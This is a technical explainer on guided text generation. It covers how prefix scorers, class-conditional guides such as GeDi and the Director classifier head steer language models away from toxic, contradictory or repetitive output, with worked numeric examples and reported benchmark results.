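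The theorem describes what the loss permits, but real networks are unlikely to behave so strangely. A network that recognizes an insult in a complete comment will probably recognize it in an incomplete one. When Li and colleagues ran a full-text classifier on replies as they grew, it flagged too many harmless replies but still caught nearly all the harmful ones.

Direct measurements of how well ordinary reward models judge partial text disagree. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, left ten pairs complete, and cut ten each to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, from shortest to longest, and on 80% of the complete ones. These percentages are very uncertain because each group was so small, and the researchers then dropped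 the ties. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested dialogue replies, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges, and reports agreement above 65% at every length tested. So the scores of such models on partial text seem to carry information, though nothing in their training guarantees it.

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to train on partial replies with inherited labels. If people preferred one reply to another, its first five tokens count as preferred to the other's first five, and so on for each length. Their Lemma 2 describes where this leads with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. For any two prefixes, σ of the difference in scores approaches the probability, in the source of the preference data, that a reply with the first beginning beats a reply with the second. If replies that open with "Sure" beat replies that open with "Well" 70%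 of the time, the scores will end up log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, apart. (One score per prefix can't reproduce every set of such frequencies. If A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no three scores fit.)

These scores are therefore calibrated for comparing prefixes, assuming that the people or models who wrote the dataset's replies also write the rest of the text. Rashid and colleagues see an advantage in not depending on the generator, because a scorer trained on one generator's rollouts must be retrained on new rollouts for every new generator. But a scorer that ignores the generator gives "Sure" the same score even when the generator follows it with worse text than the dataset's writers did.

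Training on prefixes helped in guided decoding. On Reddit summaries, the average reward was 1.57 with a full-text scorer and 2.36 with a prefix-trained one, as measured by a separate reward model on complete texts. On dialogue, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

### The average ending and the best ending

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), four of the same researchers later objected to scoring a prefix by the average reward of its completions. In their example, the generator completes one prefix in two ways, equally often, with rewards of 6 and -6. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the first prefix gets the lower score even though the best text begins with it.

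Inherited labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the best reply and two bad ones all begin with "Sure", and a middling reply begins with "Well". The dataset compares the middling reply with each of the other three. "Sure" wins one comparison and loses two, so it gets a lower score than "Well" even though the best reply begins with "Sure".

Rashid and colleagues argue that a score shouldn't depend on the generator at all, since the generator is the thing that needs improving. They train their scorer, FaRMA, so that each prefix has the score of its best possible continuation. The weighted average in the consistency condition becomes a maximum:

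V(prefix) = maximum over all tokens z of V(prefix with z added)

On Reddit summaries, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.15 for a scorer based on average endings and 1.56 for one based on inherited labels. On dialogue, its lead over inherited labels, 1.80 to 1.63, was within the margin of error. FaRMA also has a different architecture, so some of the gain may not come from using the maximum.

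The objection is sound when the goal is to find the best reply and the search controls every later token. If the search will choose the continuation that scores 6, another continuation that scores -6 is no reason to avoid their shared prefix. The objection is much weaker when the goal is to avoid toxic text, because all harmless texts are then equally good and almost any prefix can lead to one. The best-case risk is therefore close to zero for nearly every prefix. In the earlier example with toxicity scores of 0.1 and 0.8, the best-case risk is 0.1, although 31% of the continuations end badly, because a generator that picks tokens at random won't reliably take the better branch.

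A system also needs averages to remove bad texts without changing anything else. Of 100 texts in that example, 70 begin with the first token, and 63 of those end well. The other 30 begin with the second token, and only 6 of those end well. Removing the bad texts leaves 69, of which 63 (91%) begin with the first token. NADO assigns the first token this probability. A best-case scorer would leave the split at 70 to 30, because both tokens can lead to a harmless ending. Later steps would then have to push many texts into harmless endings that the generator seldom writes.

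In training, however, a best-case score avoids the penalty that an average score puts on "complete". The best-case risk stays low at "complete" because "stranger" is still possible, and jumps at "idiot" because few continuations can repair the text after that. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a method by Cao and colleagues that also focuses on text that is hard to repair. It steers away from "dead ends", which are prefixes that lead to a bad ending with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 0.9, "You are a complete idiot" is a dead end because its probability of a bad ending is 0.95, but "You are a complete" isn't.

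It isn't a mistake in itself for a score to depend on the generator. Reinforcement learning methods commonly estimate how well the current model does, improve the model, and then estimate again.

### Making partial and full scores agree

Xie and colleagues define a form of consistency that depends only on the order of scores. If one complete reply scores at least as high as another, then each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other reply's prefix of the same length. They measured this on pairs of dialogue replies, one of which people had preferred. Existing reward models, which were trained on complete replies, gave the preferred reply's prefix the higher score in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

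Five tokens seldom determine which reply people will prefer, so no forecast based on them could reach the 100% agreement that Xie and colleagues treat as the ideal. If replies with one beginning beat replies with another 57% of the time, a perfectly calibrated scorer favors the first beginning every time and agrees with people on 57% of the pairs. Taken literally, the requirement that a preferred reply's beginning score at least as high as the other reply's would also erase useful differences. If a reply that begins with "Well" ranks between two that begin with "Sure", then "Sure" must score at least as high as "Well" and also no higher, so the two must tie.

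SP-PRM cuts pairs of replies at random lengths and trains on the partial pairs, labeling each with the preference between the full replies. It also filters the pairs, because language models used in place of human judges agreed with these labels on under 45% of the five-token pairs and under 65% of the fifty-token pairs. A pair stays in the training data only if a second reward model also gives the higher rating to the partial reply that came from the preferred full reply. Pairs get more weight when this model is more confident, so one it rates at 90 to 10 counts about twice as much as one at 60 to 40.

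After training, agreement was above 55% at 5 tokens for all the scorers and reached 64.7% at 50 tokens for the largest. Training did not clearly improve agreement for very short prefixes, but it added up to about five points for longer ones. When Xie and colleagues used the scorers to guide generation, GPT-4's ratings of the texts improved by 3.6% to 10.3%. The filter contributed to this improvement. Without it, one recipe for scrambled eggs ended in "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve," and the texts became less varied overall.

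But the filter makes the scores less calibrated. Suppose that "Sure" beats "Well" in 70% of the pairs and the second reward model scores "Sure" higher. The filter then discards every pair in which "Well" won. "Sure" always wins in the remaining data, so training will push the two scores much further apart than 0.85, the gap that corresponds to a 70% win rate.

### Testing calibration at each length

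To test a forecast properly, a developer would collect prefixes of, say, 5 tokens from the current generator and have the same generator finish them with the sampling settings it will use in deployment. People or a full-text classifier would judge the endings. Within each band of scores, the average score should match the share of bad endings. The developer would then repeat the test with 10-, 20- and 50-token prefixes.

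One continuation per prefix is enough to check calibration if there are many prefixes. With 400 prefixes scored around 0.3, the observed share of bad endings has a standard error of about 0.02. Rare faults require far more prefixes, since 400 prefixes scored around 0.01 yield only about four bad endings.

Calibration should be reported separately for each prefix length because errors at different lengths can cancel. If a score of 0.3 corresponds to a true rate of 20% for short prefixes and 40% for long ones, an even mixture of the two looks perfectly calibrated at that score.

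A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between score and frequency over the bands, weighted by the number of prefixes in each. If 80% of prefixes score 0.05 and 2% of them end badly, while the other 20% score 0.5 and 30% of them end badly, the error is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.064. Park and colleagues warn that a useless scorer can do well on this measure, because one that gives every prefix the overall rate of bad endings has an error of zero. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, is better at exposing such a scorer. If a fifth of all prefixes end badly, a constant score of 0.2 has a Brier score of 0.16, while a scorer with perfect foresight would have 0.

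Published measurements of calibration on unfinished text are scarce. Park and colleagues come close. They had language models continue math solutions from every intermediate step and compared the success rates with the scores. The scores were too high, and simple rescaling wasn't enough to correct them. Retraining the scorer's last layer on the measured success rates, so that it also gave a low and a high estimate for each prefix, worked better. However, their prefixes end at solution steps, which are much longer than single tokens. Rashid and colleagues and Xie and colleagues report figures by length, but these measure the order of scores, which a badly calibrated scorer can get right. None of these studies tests the calibration of toxicity, contradiction or repetition scores at separate prefix lengths, so a developer who wants to rely on a score of 0.3 after five tokens would have to test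 it on the generator they use.

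## How can every possible next token be scored at once?

An ordinary classifier returns one score for a text. To compare the candidate tokens after a prefix, it has to process the prefix once with each candidate added. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so scoring every candidate at every position of a twenty-token comment would take about a million classifications. FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates avoids most of this work.

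The amount of computation each classification takes depends on the classifier's design. Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022) explain in *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?* that the most accurate classifiers are usually bidirectional, which means that later words affect how the network represents earlier ones. The network must therefore recompute everything when a token is added. A left-to-right classifier can reuse its computation for the prefix, but it still needs a separate pass for each candidate token.

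A language model takes only the prefix as input and gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary as output. GeDi turns these probabilities into classifier scores. (Director gets a similar saving from its extra output layer.)

### Two labels and Bayes' rule

GeDi is short for "generative discriminator". Krause and colleagues train a small language model on labeled texts, each with its label in front, so that the model learns how toxic comments continue and how harmless ones do. Such a model is a class-conditional language model, and in GeDi it serves as a guide for a larger generator. At each step of generation:

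1. The guide processes the prefix twice, once with the label "harmless" in front and once with "toxic". Each pass gives a probability for every candidate token.
2. For each label, the system multiplies the candidate's probability by the probability of the prefix, which it already has from earlier steps. The product is the likelihood of the longer text under that label.
3. Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into a score. If both labels are equally common, the rule is

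P(harmless | text) = P(text | harmless) / (P(text | harmless) + P(text | toxic))

where "text" means the prefix with the candidate added.

Suppose the guide assigns "You are a complete" twice as much probability under the toxic label as under the harmless one. The score before the next word is then 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The table gives invented probabilities for three candidates, and other words share the remaining probability.

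| Candidate | Probability under "harmless" | Probability under "toxic" | Score for harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02/(0.02 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.02 |
| stranger | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50/(0.50 + 2 × 0.10) = 0.71 |
| mystery | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20/(0.20 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.67 |

The same two passes score the other 50,254 tokens. The system then raises each score to a power and multiplies it by the generator's probability for that token. It can also remove tokens with low scores.

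The training labels describe complete texts, so each score is a forecast of the finished text's label. A score equals the average of the next scores only if the guide generates the text, by sampling a label according to the current score and then continuing under that label. In the example, the average over all next words would then be 0.33 again. The generator assigns different probabilities to the next words, so for its texts the average usually differs from the current score.

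### What both labels share cancels out

Developers still need the generator because a class-conditional model trained on positive and negative movie reviews, if asked to write under the positive label itself, would write positive movie reviews whatever the developer wanted it to write about.

Comparing the two labels removes most of this bias. If "film" has a probability of 0.03 under both labels, adding it to the text leaves the score unchanged, so its probability as the next word depends only on the generator. If "wonderful" has a probability of 0.01 under the positive label and 0.001 under the negative one, adding it multiplies the odds that the text is positive by ten. A guide trained only on movie reviews can therefore make a story more cheerful without turning it into a review.

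However, the ratio cancels only what the two labels share. If most of the negative reviews in the collection are about horror films, "blood" will count as negative, even in a story set in a hospital. Errors in the two probabilities don't cancel either. They matter most for rare tokens, where a tiny absolute error can change the ratio tenfold. During guided decoding, a rare token with a wrongly high score usually does little harm, because the generator also gives it a tiny probability.

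### Training on whole texts, scoring parts of them

Krause and colleagues train the guide on a weighted sum of two losses:

λ × (language-modeling loss) + (1 - λ) × (classification loss)

The language-modeling loss is the average of -log p over the tokens of a text, with its correct label in front. It involves no comparison between the labels. The classification loss is -log of the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to the correct label, so training on it makes a toxic text more likely under the toxic label and less likely under the harmless one.

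A toxic text of 20 tokens might have a log-likelihood of -60 under the toxic label and -64 under the harmless one. Its language-modeling loss is 60/20, or 3. GeDi divides the difference between the two log-likelihoods, 4, by the length to get 0.2, so the classification loss is -log σ(0.2), or 0.60. With a λ of 0.6, which Chaffin and colleagues took from GeDi, the total loss is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 2.04.

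The classification loss uses only complete texts, but generation requires scores for prefixes. As with reward models trained on complete replies, this loss would be just as low if the whole difference of 4 came from the final full stop. The language-modeling loss makes that unlikely because it trains the probability of every token under its label. If those probabilities were exactly right, Bayes' rule would give the right score for every prefix of a text from the same source. How useful GeDi's scores are on partial text therefore depends mainly on the language-modeling loss.

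When Chaffin and colleagues trained their own version of GeDi, they saw no significant difference when they removed the language-modeling term by setting λ to zero. But they trained their classifiers on texts of varying lengths, so the model probably learned about unfinished text directly from the classification loss.

### Dividing by the length

Without the division by length, small errors add up. If the guide wrongly favors one label by 0.05 per token in log-likelihood, the error reaches 10 after 200 tokens, and Bayes' rule turns that into a score above 0.9999. Dividing by the number of tokens stops this growth, but it also shrinks real evidence. With equally common labels, a log-likelihood difference of 4 over 20 tokens gives a score of σ(4), or 0.98, without the division and σ(4/20), or 0.55, with it.

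The division also makes each word count for less as the text gets longer. In the table, the evidence from "stranger" and "idiot" differs by log(150), or about 5.0. At the fifth token, where "idiot" appears, the division reduces this difference to 1.0. At the hundredth token, it would reduce it to 0.05, so choosing "idiot" over "stranger" would barely change the score, for example from 0.50 to about 0.51.

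To compensate, GeDi multiplies the divided difference by a scale that it learns during training. A scale of 20 restores the score of 0.98 in the 20-token example, but GeDi uses the same scale for all lengths. At 5 tokens, dividing by 5 and multiplying by 20 makes the difference four times larger, so a difference of 1 gives a score of 0.98 instead of 0.73. At 100 tokens, the difference becomes five times smaller, so a difference of 4 gives 0.69 instead of 0.98.

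Training fits the scale to whole texts, so it suits their typical length. A scale that works for 100-token comments makes the same evidence count twenty times as much in a five-token prefix. The guide may therefore be much too confident early in a text, even if its scores for complete texts are well calibrated.

The candidates at one position all produce texts of the same length, so the division and the scale don't change their order, only how strongly the guide favors one over another. Raising the scores to a power strengthens that preference again, but a fixed power has the same limitation as a fixed scale.

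### Speed, toxicity and fluency

In the main experiments, a guide with 345 million parameters steered GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. Two passes through the guide take less than half the computation of one pass through the generator. Krause and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per token for GeDi and 3.116 for PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier's gradients to repeatedly adjust the generator's internal activations. At those speeds, a 400-token reply would take 38 seconds with GeDi and nearly 21 minutes with PPLM. However, PPLM is unusually slow, so we can't infer much from this comparison about GeDi's advantage over a small classifier that scores 200 candidates.

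The saving also disappears if a system needs only a few scores at each position. Chaffin and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search usually extended a few continuations far ahead instead of comparing many next tokens. With its usual settings, GeDi needed an average of 1,685 more passes than an ordinary left-to-right classifier on a dataset of Amazon reviews.

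For detoxification, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on labeled online comments. A comment can turn toxic at any word, so the guide can't assign an unfinished one a high probability of being harmless. To compensate, the researchers had to add a bias of 2 toward the harmless label, which raises a neutral score of 0.5 to 0.88. Human raters found GPT-2 XL's text significantly less toxic with the guide than without it, and its linguistic quality did not suffer.

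A later comparison is less favorable to GeDi on fluency. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) lists results for making GPT-2 Large write positive text. Its figures for older methods come from previous work. After neutral openings, GeDi produced positive text 86% of the time, up from 50% for the unguided model. After negative openings, it did so 27% of the time, up from zero. Perplexity rose from 11.31 to 58.41, which suggests that the text became much less natural. DExperts, which also steers with a pair of contrasting language models, did better on all three measures, with 94%, 36% and a perplexity of 25.83, so contrasting two models doesn't have to reduce fluency as much as GeDi did here.

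The same table includes generators trained with PPO, which need no guide when generating text. They produced positive text 94% of the time after neutral openings and 43% after negative ones, with a perplexity of 15.16. Perplexity penalizes unusual text as well as bad text, and this was a sentiment task, so the result doesn't contradict the human ratings for detoxification. But it suggests that training can provide stronger control with less damage to the text.

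Chaffin and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the scores themselves. They built a bidirectional classifier, a left-to-right classifier and a GeDi-style guide from the same BERT network, so differences in size or earlier training couldn't explain the results. All three were no better than chance on the shortest prefixes, but their accuracy rose quickly as the text grew. The bidirectional classifier ended up the most accurate and the GeDi-style guide the least, though the gaps were small.

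The gaps were larger in the generated texts. On the Amazon reviews, using the GeDi-style guide lowered the share of texts with the requested sentiment by about ten percentage points, although its accuracy as a classifier was similar. Chaffin and colleagues suspect its scores were too cautious, since it gave the correct label a significantly lower average score than the other classifiers did. Tree search uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a score of 0.55 for the correct label helps less than one of 0.98. Length normalization could produce such scores, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

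The GeDi-style guide's cautious scores are an advantage on unfamiliar text. When Chaffin and colleagues gave the classifiers random sequences, its scores stayed much closer to 0.5, while the ordinary classifiers tended to favor one label strongly. The researchers give no figures for this result.

The amount of labeled data may also determine which kind of classifier works better. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained class-conditional language models and ordinary classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. Among the largest models, which had 12 layers, the class-conditional ones were more accurate when there were few examples. Their lead shrank as the data grew, and the ordinary classifiers were ahead on the full datasets. The class-conditional models were also more sensitive to missing tokens. Their F1 score fell by 10% when 37.8% of the tokens were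 removed, while the same drop in the ordinary classifiers took the removal of 51.1%. These results may not carry over to GeDi's guide, which starts from a pretrained language model and has to judge prefixes.

### Could the scores train a generator?

Salesforce, which developed GeDi, argued for guiding a model instead of fine-tuning it on the grounds that it is difficult to teach a model what not to do. It said it would be hard to prevent offensive text by fine-tuning on new data without making the output much less varied. Methods that train on negative examples address this problem, and GeDi's scores would suit them well.

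A language model can predict the next token at every position of an existing text in one pass. Scoring every candidate at every position of the twenty-token comment would therefore take two passes through the guide instead of a million classifications. A training method could use these scores to lower the probability of "idiot" and to choose which words should gain the probability it loses. The unlikelihood loss alone can't choose those words.

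No published method appears to train a separate generator on GeDi's scores. GeDi's own training loss comes close, because its classification term lowers the probability of toxic texts under the harmless label. Krause and colleagues also tried generating text directly from a model trained this way, instead of using it to guide another model. But the term applies to the likelihood of the whole text, so under the harmless label it lowers the probability of harmless words in a toxic text, such as "timetable", along with toxic ones, such as "idiot".

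*T-REG* (2024) trains a generator on scores that resemble GeDi's. It adds token-level rewards to training on preferred and rejected replies. A language model processes each reply under two prompts, one asking for a better revision and the other for a worse one. For each token, the method compares the probabilities under the two prompts and converts the result into a reward between -0.5 and 0.5. If a token is four times as probable under the "better" prompt, the logistic function gives 0.8, and subtracting 0.5 leaves a reward of 0.3. A token that is equally probable under both prompts gets a reward of zero.

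The prompts replace GeDi's labels, so nobody has to train a guide. The scoring model is the reference model, normally a copy of the generator from before training, so the rewards can reflect only distinctions that this model already makes. *T-REG* compares the probabilities of one token at a time, whereas GeDi adds up the evidence from the whole prefix. *T-REG* therefore doesn't need to divide by length, and an insult can receive as large a penalty at token 200 as at token 5. However, it assigns rewards only to the tokens that appear in the replies, even though the same two passes also provide probabilities for all the alternatives.

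## Can one model both write and judge?

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary in two passes, but it needs a second language model. Director, by Arora and colleagues, uses a single model to both write and judge. The model already computes an internal representation of the prefix to predict the next token, and Director uses the same representation to judge every token that could come next.

### Two outputs for every token

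The representation is a list of numbers, 1,024 of them in the model that Arora and colleagues used for their main safety tests. The language-model head has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which it combines with the representation to get that token's logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Director adds a classifier head of the same shape as the language model head, with its own weights for each token. The classifier head applies the logistic function to each logit separately to get the probability that the token is acceptable. A logit of 2.2 gives 0.9, a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of -2.2 gives 0.1. Unlike the softmax's probabilities, these don't have to add up to one, so the head can give almost every token a high probability after prefixes where almost any token is acceptable.

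Training alternates between batches of ordinary text and batches of labeled text. For ordinary text the loss is L_LM, the usual -log p of each token. For labeled text it is L_class, which is -log of the probability that the classifier head gave to the correct label. The overall loss is

L = L_LM + γ L_class

where γ sets the weight of the classification loss. For toxicity and contradiction, each token inherits the label of its whole text, as in FUDGE.

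During generation, the system combines the two heads:

P(next token) = P_LM × P_class^γ / Z

Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. Here γ can differ from its value in training. The table shows one step after "You are a complete", with invented probabilities for a three-word vocabulary.

| Candidate | P_LM | P_class | Result with γ = 1 | Result with γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
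| stranger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| mystery | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With γ at 1, the products are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.05, and Z is 0.38. Setting γ to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and Arora and colleagues used this value for contradictions. For toxicity they used 5, which reduces the probability of "mystery" almost to zero even though its classifier score of 0.5 favors neither class. This happens because 0.9 to the fifth power is about 19 times 0.5 to the fifth power.

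The safest models used a low γ in training and a high γ in generation, but raising γ during generation steadily lowered the quality of the text. The paper gives the chosen safety model's training γ as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another.

### Where "idiot" loses its probability

Suppose the labeled data contains the toxic comment "You are a complete idiot". The language-model head gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6, and the classifier head gives it a 0.5 probability of being acceptable. The loss on that token depends only on the classifier's probability, so it is -log(1 - 0.5), or 0.69. Training lowers that probability, and once it reaches 0.1 the loss is 0.11.

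Training on the negative example changes the classifier head and the transformer layers that both heads share, but not the language-model head's weights. During generation, the system multiplies the two heads' outputs, which makes "idiot" unlikely.

Changes in the shared layers can also move the language-model head's probabilities, but the classification loss doesn't determine the direction. A representation that makes insults easier to recognize could also make them easier to predict. With γ at zero, "idiot" would probably return to about 0.6. But the separation lets a developer who finds errors in the classifier lower γ without retraining.

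Adolphs and colleagues tried a version with less separate heads, in which the classifier reuses the language model's logits, adjusted only by a learned scale and bias. A negative example then directly lowers the language model's logit for "idiot". In their tests, 94.4% of this version's replies were safe, compared with 95.2% for the standard Director.

### One label for 50,257 outputs

A labeled text has only one token at each position, so it labels only one of the classifier head's outputs there. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that leaves the other 50,256 unlabeled. The language-model head doesn't have this problem because its probabilities must add up to one, so raising the observed token's probability lowers all the others.

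Gaps in the labeled data matter more for Director than for FUDGE. FUDGE's classifier takes the candidate token as part of its input and scores all candidates with the same final weights. In Director, "idiot" and "buffoon" each have their own weights in the classifier head. If "buffoon" never occurs in the labeled data, no label trains its weights, but the representation they multiply keeps changing. Its score could arbitrarily end up at 0.9 or 0.1, and the system would still use it during generation.

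Arora and colleagues' remedy is a regularizer, an extra loss term that pulls the unlabeled outputs toward 0.5. It averages (s - 0.5)² over those outputs, where s is an output's probability, so an output of 0.9 contributes 0.16 and an output of 0.5 contributes nothing. When "stranger" follows "You are a complete" in a harmless comment, training moves the output for "stranger" toward 1 and the outputs for "idiot" and "buffoon" slightly toward 0.5. The term averages over so many outputs that its effect on any one of them is tiny, so it should matter most for tokens that rarely or never get a label.

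The regularizer makes arbitrary scores less likely, but it can't supply the information that "buffoon" is an insult. With a score of 0.5, "buffoon" gets the same treatment as a harmless word that is also missing from the labeled data.

### Tests on toxicity and contradiction

For the toxicity test, Arora and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter version of the chatbot BlenderBot, trained on Reddit conversations. They gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, and it often replied in the same tone. A separately trained classifier judged whether each reply was safe. For the contradiction test, they used conversations from DECODE, a dataset whose replies people had labeled as contradictory or not, and again had a classifier judge the new replies.

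The Director paper compares Director with three methods that use a separate classifier of 300 million parameters. The first is a reranker, which picks the best of the generator's finished candidate replies. The other two are FUDGE and PACER, a variant of FUDGE that also reranks the finished replies.

| Method | Safe replies | Seconds per example | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per example |
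|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 60.7% | 0.228 | 77.0% | 0.195 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.988 | 88.0% | 7.347 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.726 | 91.5% | 7.561 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.247 | 87.0% | 0.203 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.316 | 92.1% | 0.190 |
| Director with frozen language model | 77.5% | 0.523 | 91.4% | 0.238 |
| Director with regularizer | 93.3% | 0.286 | 94.2% | 0.238 |

In the toxicity test, the reranker was the same classifier that graded the replies, so it could fail only when it found no safe reply among the candidates. This apparently happened for about a quarter of the prompts. Director did much better, even though its classifier was not the grader, so guiding the text as it was written seems to have helped a great deal.

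FUDGE's poor result on toxicity may be partly due to the setup. Arora and colleagues let it rescore only the generator's 10 most probable tokens, whereas Yang and Klein used 200. If most of the 10 lead toward a hostile reply, rescoring them can't reduce toxicity much.

On contradictions, Director's lead over PACER was tiny without the regularizer, and its main advantage was speed. FUDGE and PACER took roughly 9 to 39 times as long as the generator alone. Director was about as fast as the generator because its extra head adds only one calculation of the kind the language-model head already performs. The smaller timing differences in the table probably mean little, since the frozen version took 0.523 seconds on the toxicity task and the standard Director took 0.316, even though they have the same architecture.

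In the frozen version, only the classifier head is trained on the labeled text, so the original generator doesn't change. This version gives safe replies 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% when the shared layers are also trained. Arora and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker classifier, since a single layer has to work with representations the network developed for predicting text. Training the shared layers might also have made the language-model head less toxic. Generating text from the fully trained model with γ set to zero would show how much of the improvement came from that. In preliminary tests, a classifier head with more layers was more accurate but needed more memory and time.

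BlenderBot's encoder processes the conversation so far, and its decoder writes the reply. Most of the safety labels came from single comments with no conversation before them, so Arora and colleagues used each comment as both the encoder's input and the reply. This worked better on validation data than leaving the conversation empty or using only longer dialogues.

It also means that the classifier head had access to the end of a comment when it scored the first word, so it didn't have to learn to forecast anything. It may have partly learned not to repeat offensive words from the prompt. That would help in this test, because the unmodified generator often repeated them.

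The grading classifier had learned from the same safety datasets as Director, so the two could make the same mistakes. Human ratings suggest that the improvement was real but that the classifier was too lenient. People judged 107 of Director's 150 replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the generator's 150 (36%). They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the generator's 17 times, with 66 ties.

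Director's replies in ordinary conversation were about as good as those of the generator alone. Generation F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reply a person wrote, was 0.156 for Director and 0.159 for the generator in the toxicity experiment. Both scored 0.171 in the contradiction experiment. Director also produced the most safe replies with a larger generator of 3 billion parameters, at 86.2%, compared with 66.6% for the reranker and 56.1% for the generator alone.

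### Repetition, with labels from a rule

To train Director to avoid repetition, Arora and colleagues labeled each token directly instead of using inherited labels. They had GPT-2 Medium continue short passages, always choosing the most probable next token. A program then marked whether each token was part of a repeated sequence, and they trained the classifier head on these marks.

Director's baselines included two forms of unlikelihood training. The token-level form penalizes repeated tokens at each position of existing text. In the sequence-level form, the generator writes new text during training and the loss penalizes repetitions in it. Another baseline used no training and forbade GPT-2 to repeat any sequence of three tokens. The repeat score in the table combines repetitions of one to five tokens and gives more weight to longer ones.

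| Method | Repeat score | Repeated four-token sequences per text | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 74.75 | 13.54 | 50.8 |
| Director with frozen language model | 34.27 | 2.86 | 37.3 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 32.08 | 2.70 | 37.2 |
| Three-token repeats forbidden | 20.99 | 0.11 | 44.2 |
| Best Director | 20.50 | 0.72 | 30.3 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 16.30 | 0.65 | 29.7 |

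Arora and colleagues describe the score as the equivalent number of repeated tokens, but it can't be a literal count, because GPT-2's score is higher than the average length of its texts. Counts of repeated four-token sequences are easier to interpret. Director's shorter texts leave less room for repetition, but that explains little of the difference. Per 100 tokens, GPT-2 repeated about 27 such sequences and Director about 2.4. A version of Director that had to write 52 tokens repeated only 1.7.

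The best Director was trained with penalties on repeated sequences of up to four tokens, weighted by sequence length. The regularizer didn't clearly help on this task. Director scored 23.34 with it, while two versions without it scored 25.33 when trained on three-token repeats and 22.92 when trained on four-token repeats.

Sequence-level unlikelihood training did best on this score, and the resulting model needs no classifier when it writes. But it takes more compute to train because the generator has to keep producing new text, while Director needed GPT-2's texts only once. The simple ban did about as well as Director on the overall score, so reducing repetition isn't the best reason to use a classifier head. However, Arora and colleagues show examples in which the ban only leads GPT-2 to repeat itself in slightly different words.

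### Learning from users' ratings

Most later work with Director came from Meta, where it was developed. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) trained it on conversations in which people rated each chatbot reply as good or bad. Director raised the share of good replies from 33.2% to 37.8% for BlenderBot 2, a chatbot with about 3 billion parameters that can search the internet. A reranker trained on the same ratings reached 36.1%. For SeeKeR, a stronger chatbot of similar size, Director raised the share from 49.3% to 55.5%, and the reranker reached 53.7%.

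Although the models gave fewer bad replies, people's overall ratings of the conversations did not improve. On a five-point scale, the ratings went from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR.

The best results came from training the classifier head on the good and bad ratings and the language-model head on people's corrections, such as better search queries. BlenderBot 2 then gave good replies 47.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% when it learned from the corrections alone, and its overall rating rose to 3.38. Meta's report on the next version, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), lists this combination as the best method and says the team expected to use such findings in a later release.

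Chatbot users rate few replies, about 5% to 6% for BlenderBot 3. So in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) kept just 20% of the ratings and trained another classifier to fill in the rest. They also trained a model to rewrite bad replies using the complaints that followed them. A chatbot trained only on the good and corrected replies gave good replies 41.9% of the time. Adding Director, which could also learn from the bad replies, raised this to 45.5%, but generation F1 on new topics fell from 18.5 to 17.7.

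Most of the classifier head's labels in this setup came from another classifier. That classifier was about 95% accurate when its input included the user's next message, which often contained a complaint, but only about 75% accurate without it. (These figures average the accuracy on good and bad replies.) On conversations from a deployed chatbot, where users didn't have to explain what was wrong, its accuracy was about 60% even with the next message. Director would learn many of that classifier's mistakes from such labels.

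### Blander replies

Training the two heads together made the language-model head slightly worse at predicting text in some experiments. Arora and colleagues suspect that the shared layers can't serve both tasks equally well, and that the problem might disappear in larger models. But this measures only the language-model head, and the generated text also depends on the classifier and on γ.

That text tends to be bland. Director often answered insults with an apology, such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such replies can be generic or off-topic, but suggest they may be a good way to respond to abuse. The high γ could contribute to the blandness. If words that are common in safe comments score 0.9 and rare harmless words stay near 0.5, raising the scores to the fifth power strongly favors the common ones.

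Avoiding one fault can also introduce another. In the repetition experiment, GPT-2 received a headline about a Canadian woman who survived three days stranded in a car, and repeated it over and over. Director didn't repeat the headline, but wrote that the woman had died. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but the repetition labels wouldn't discourage them.

An independent test supports the concern about blandness. In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) compared Director with their own training method, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. They sampled 25 replies to each prompt. At least one reply was toxic for 45.0% of prompts with a model trained only on safe replies, and for 16.4% with Director.

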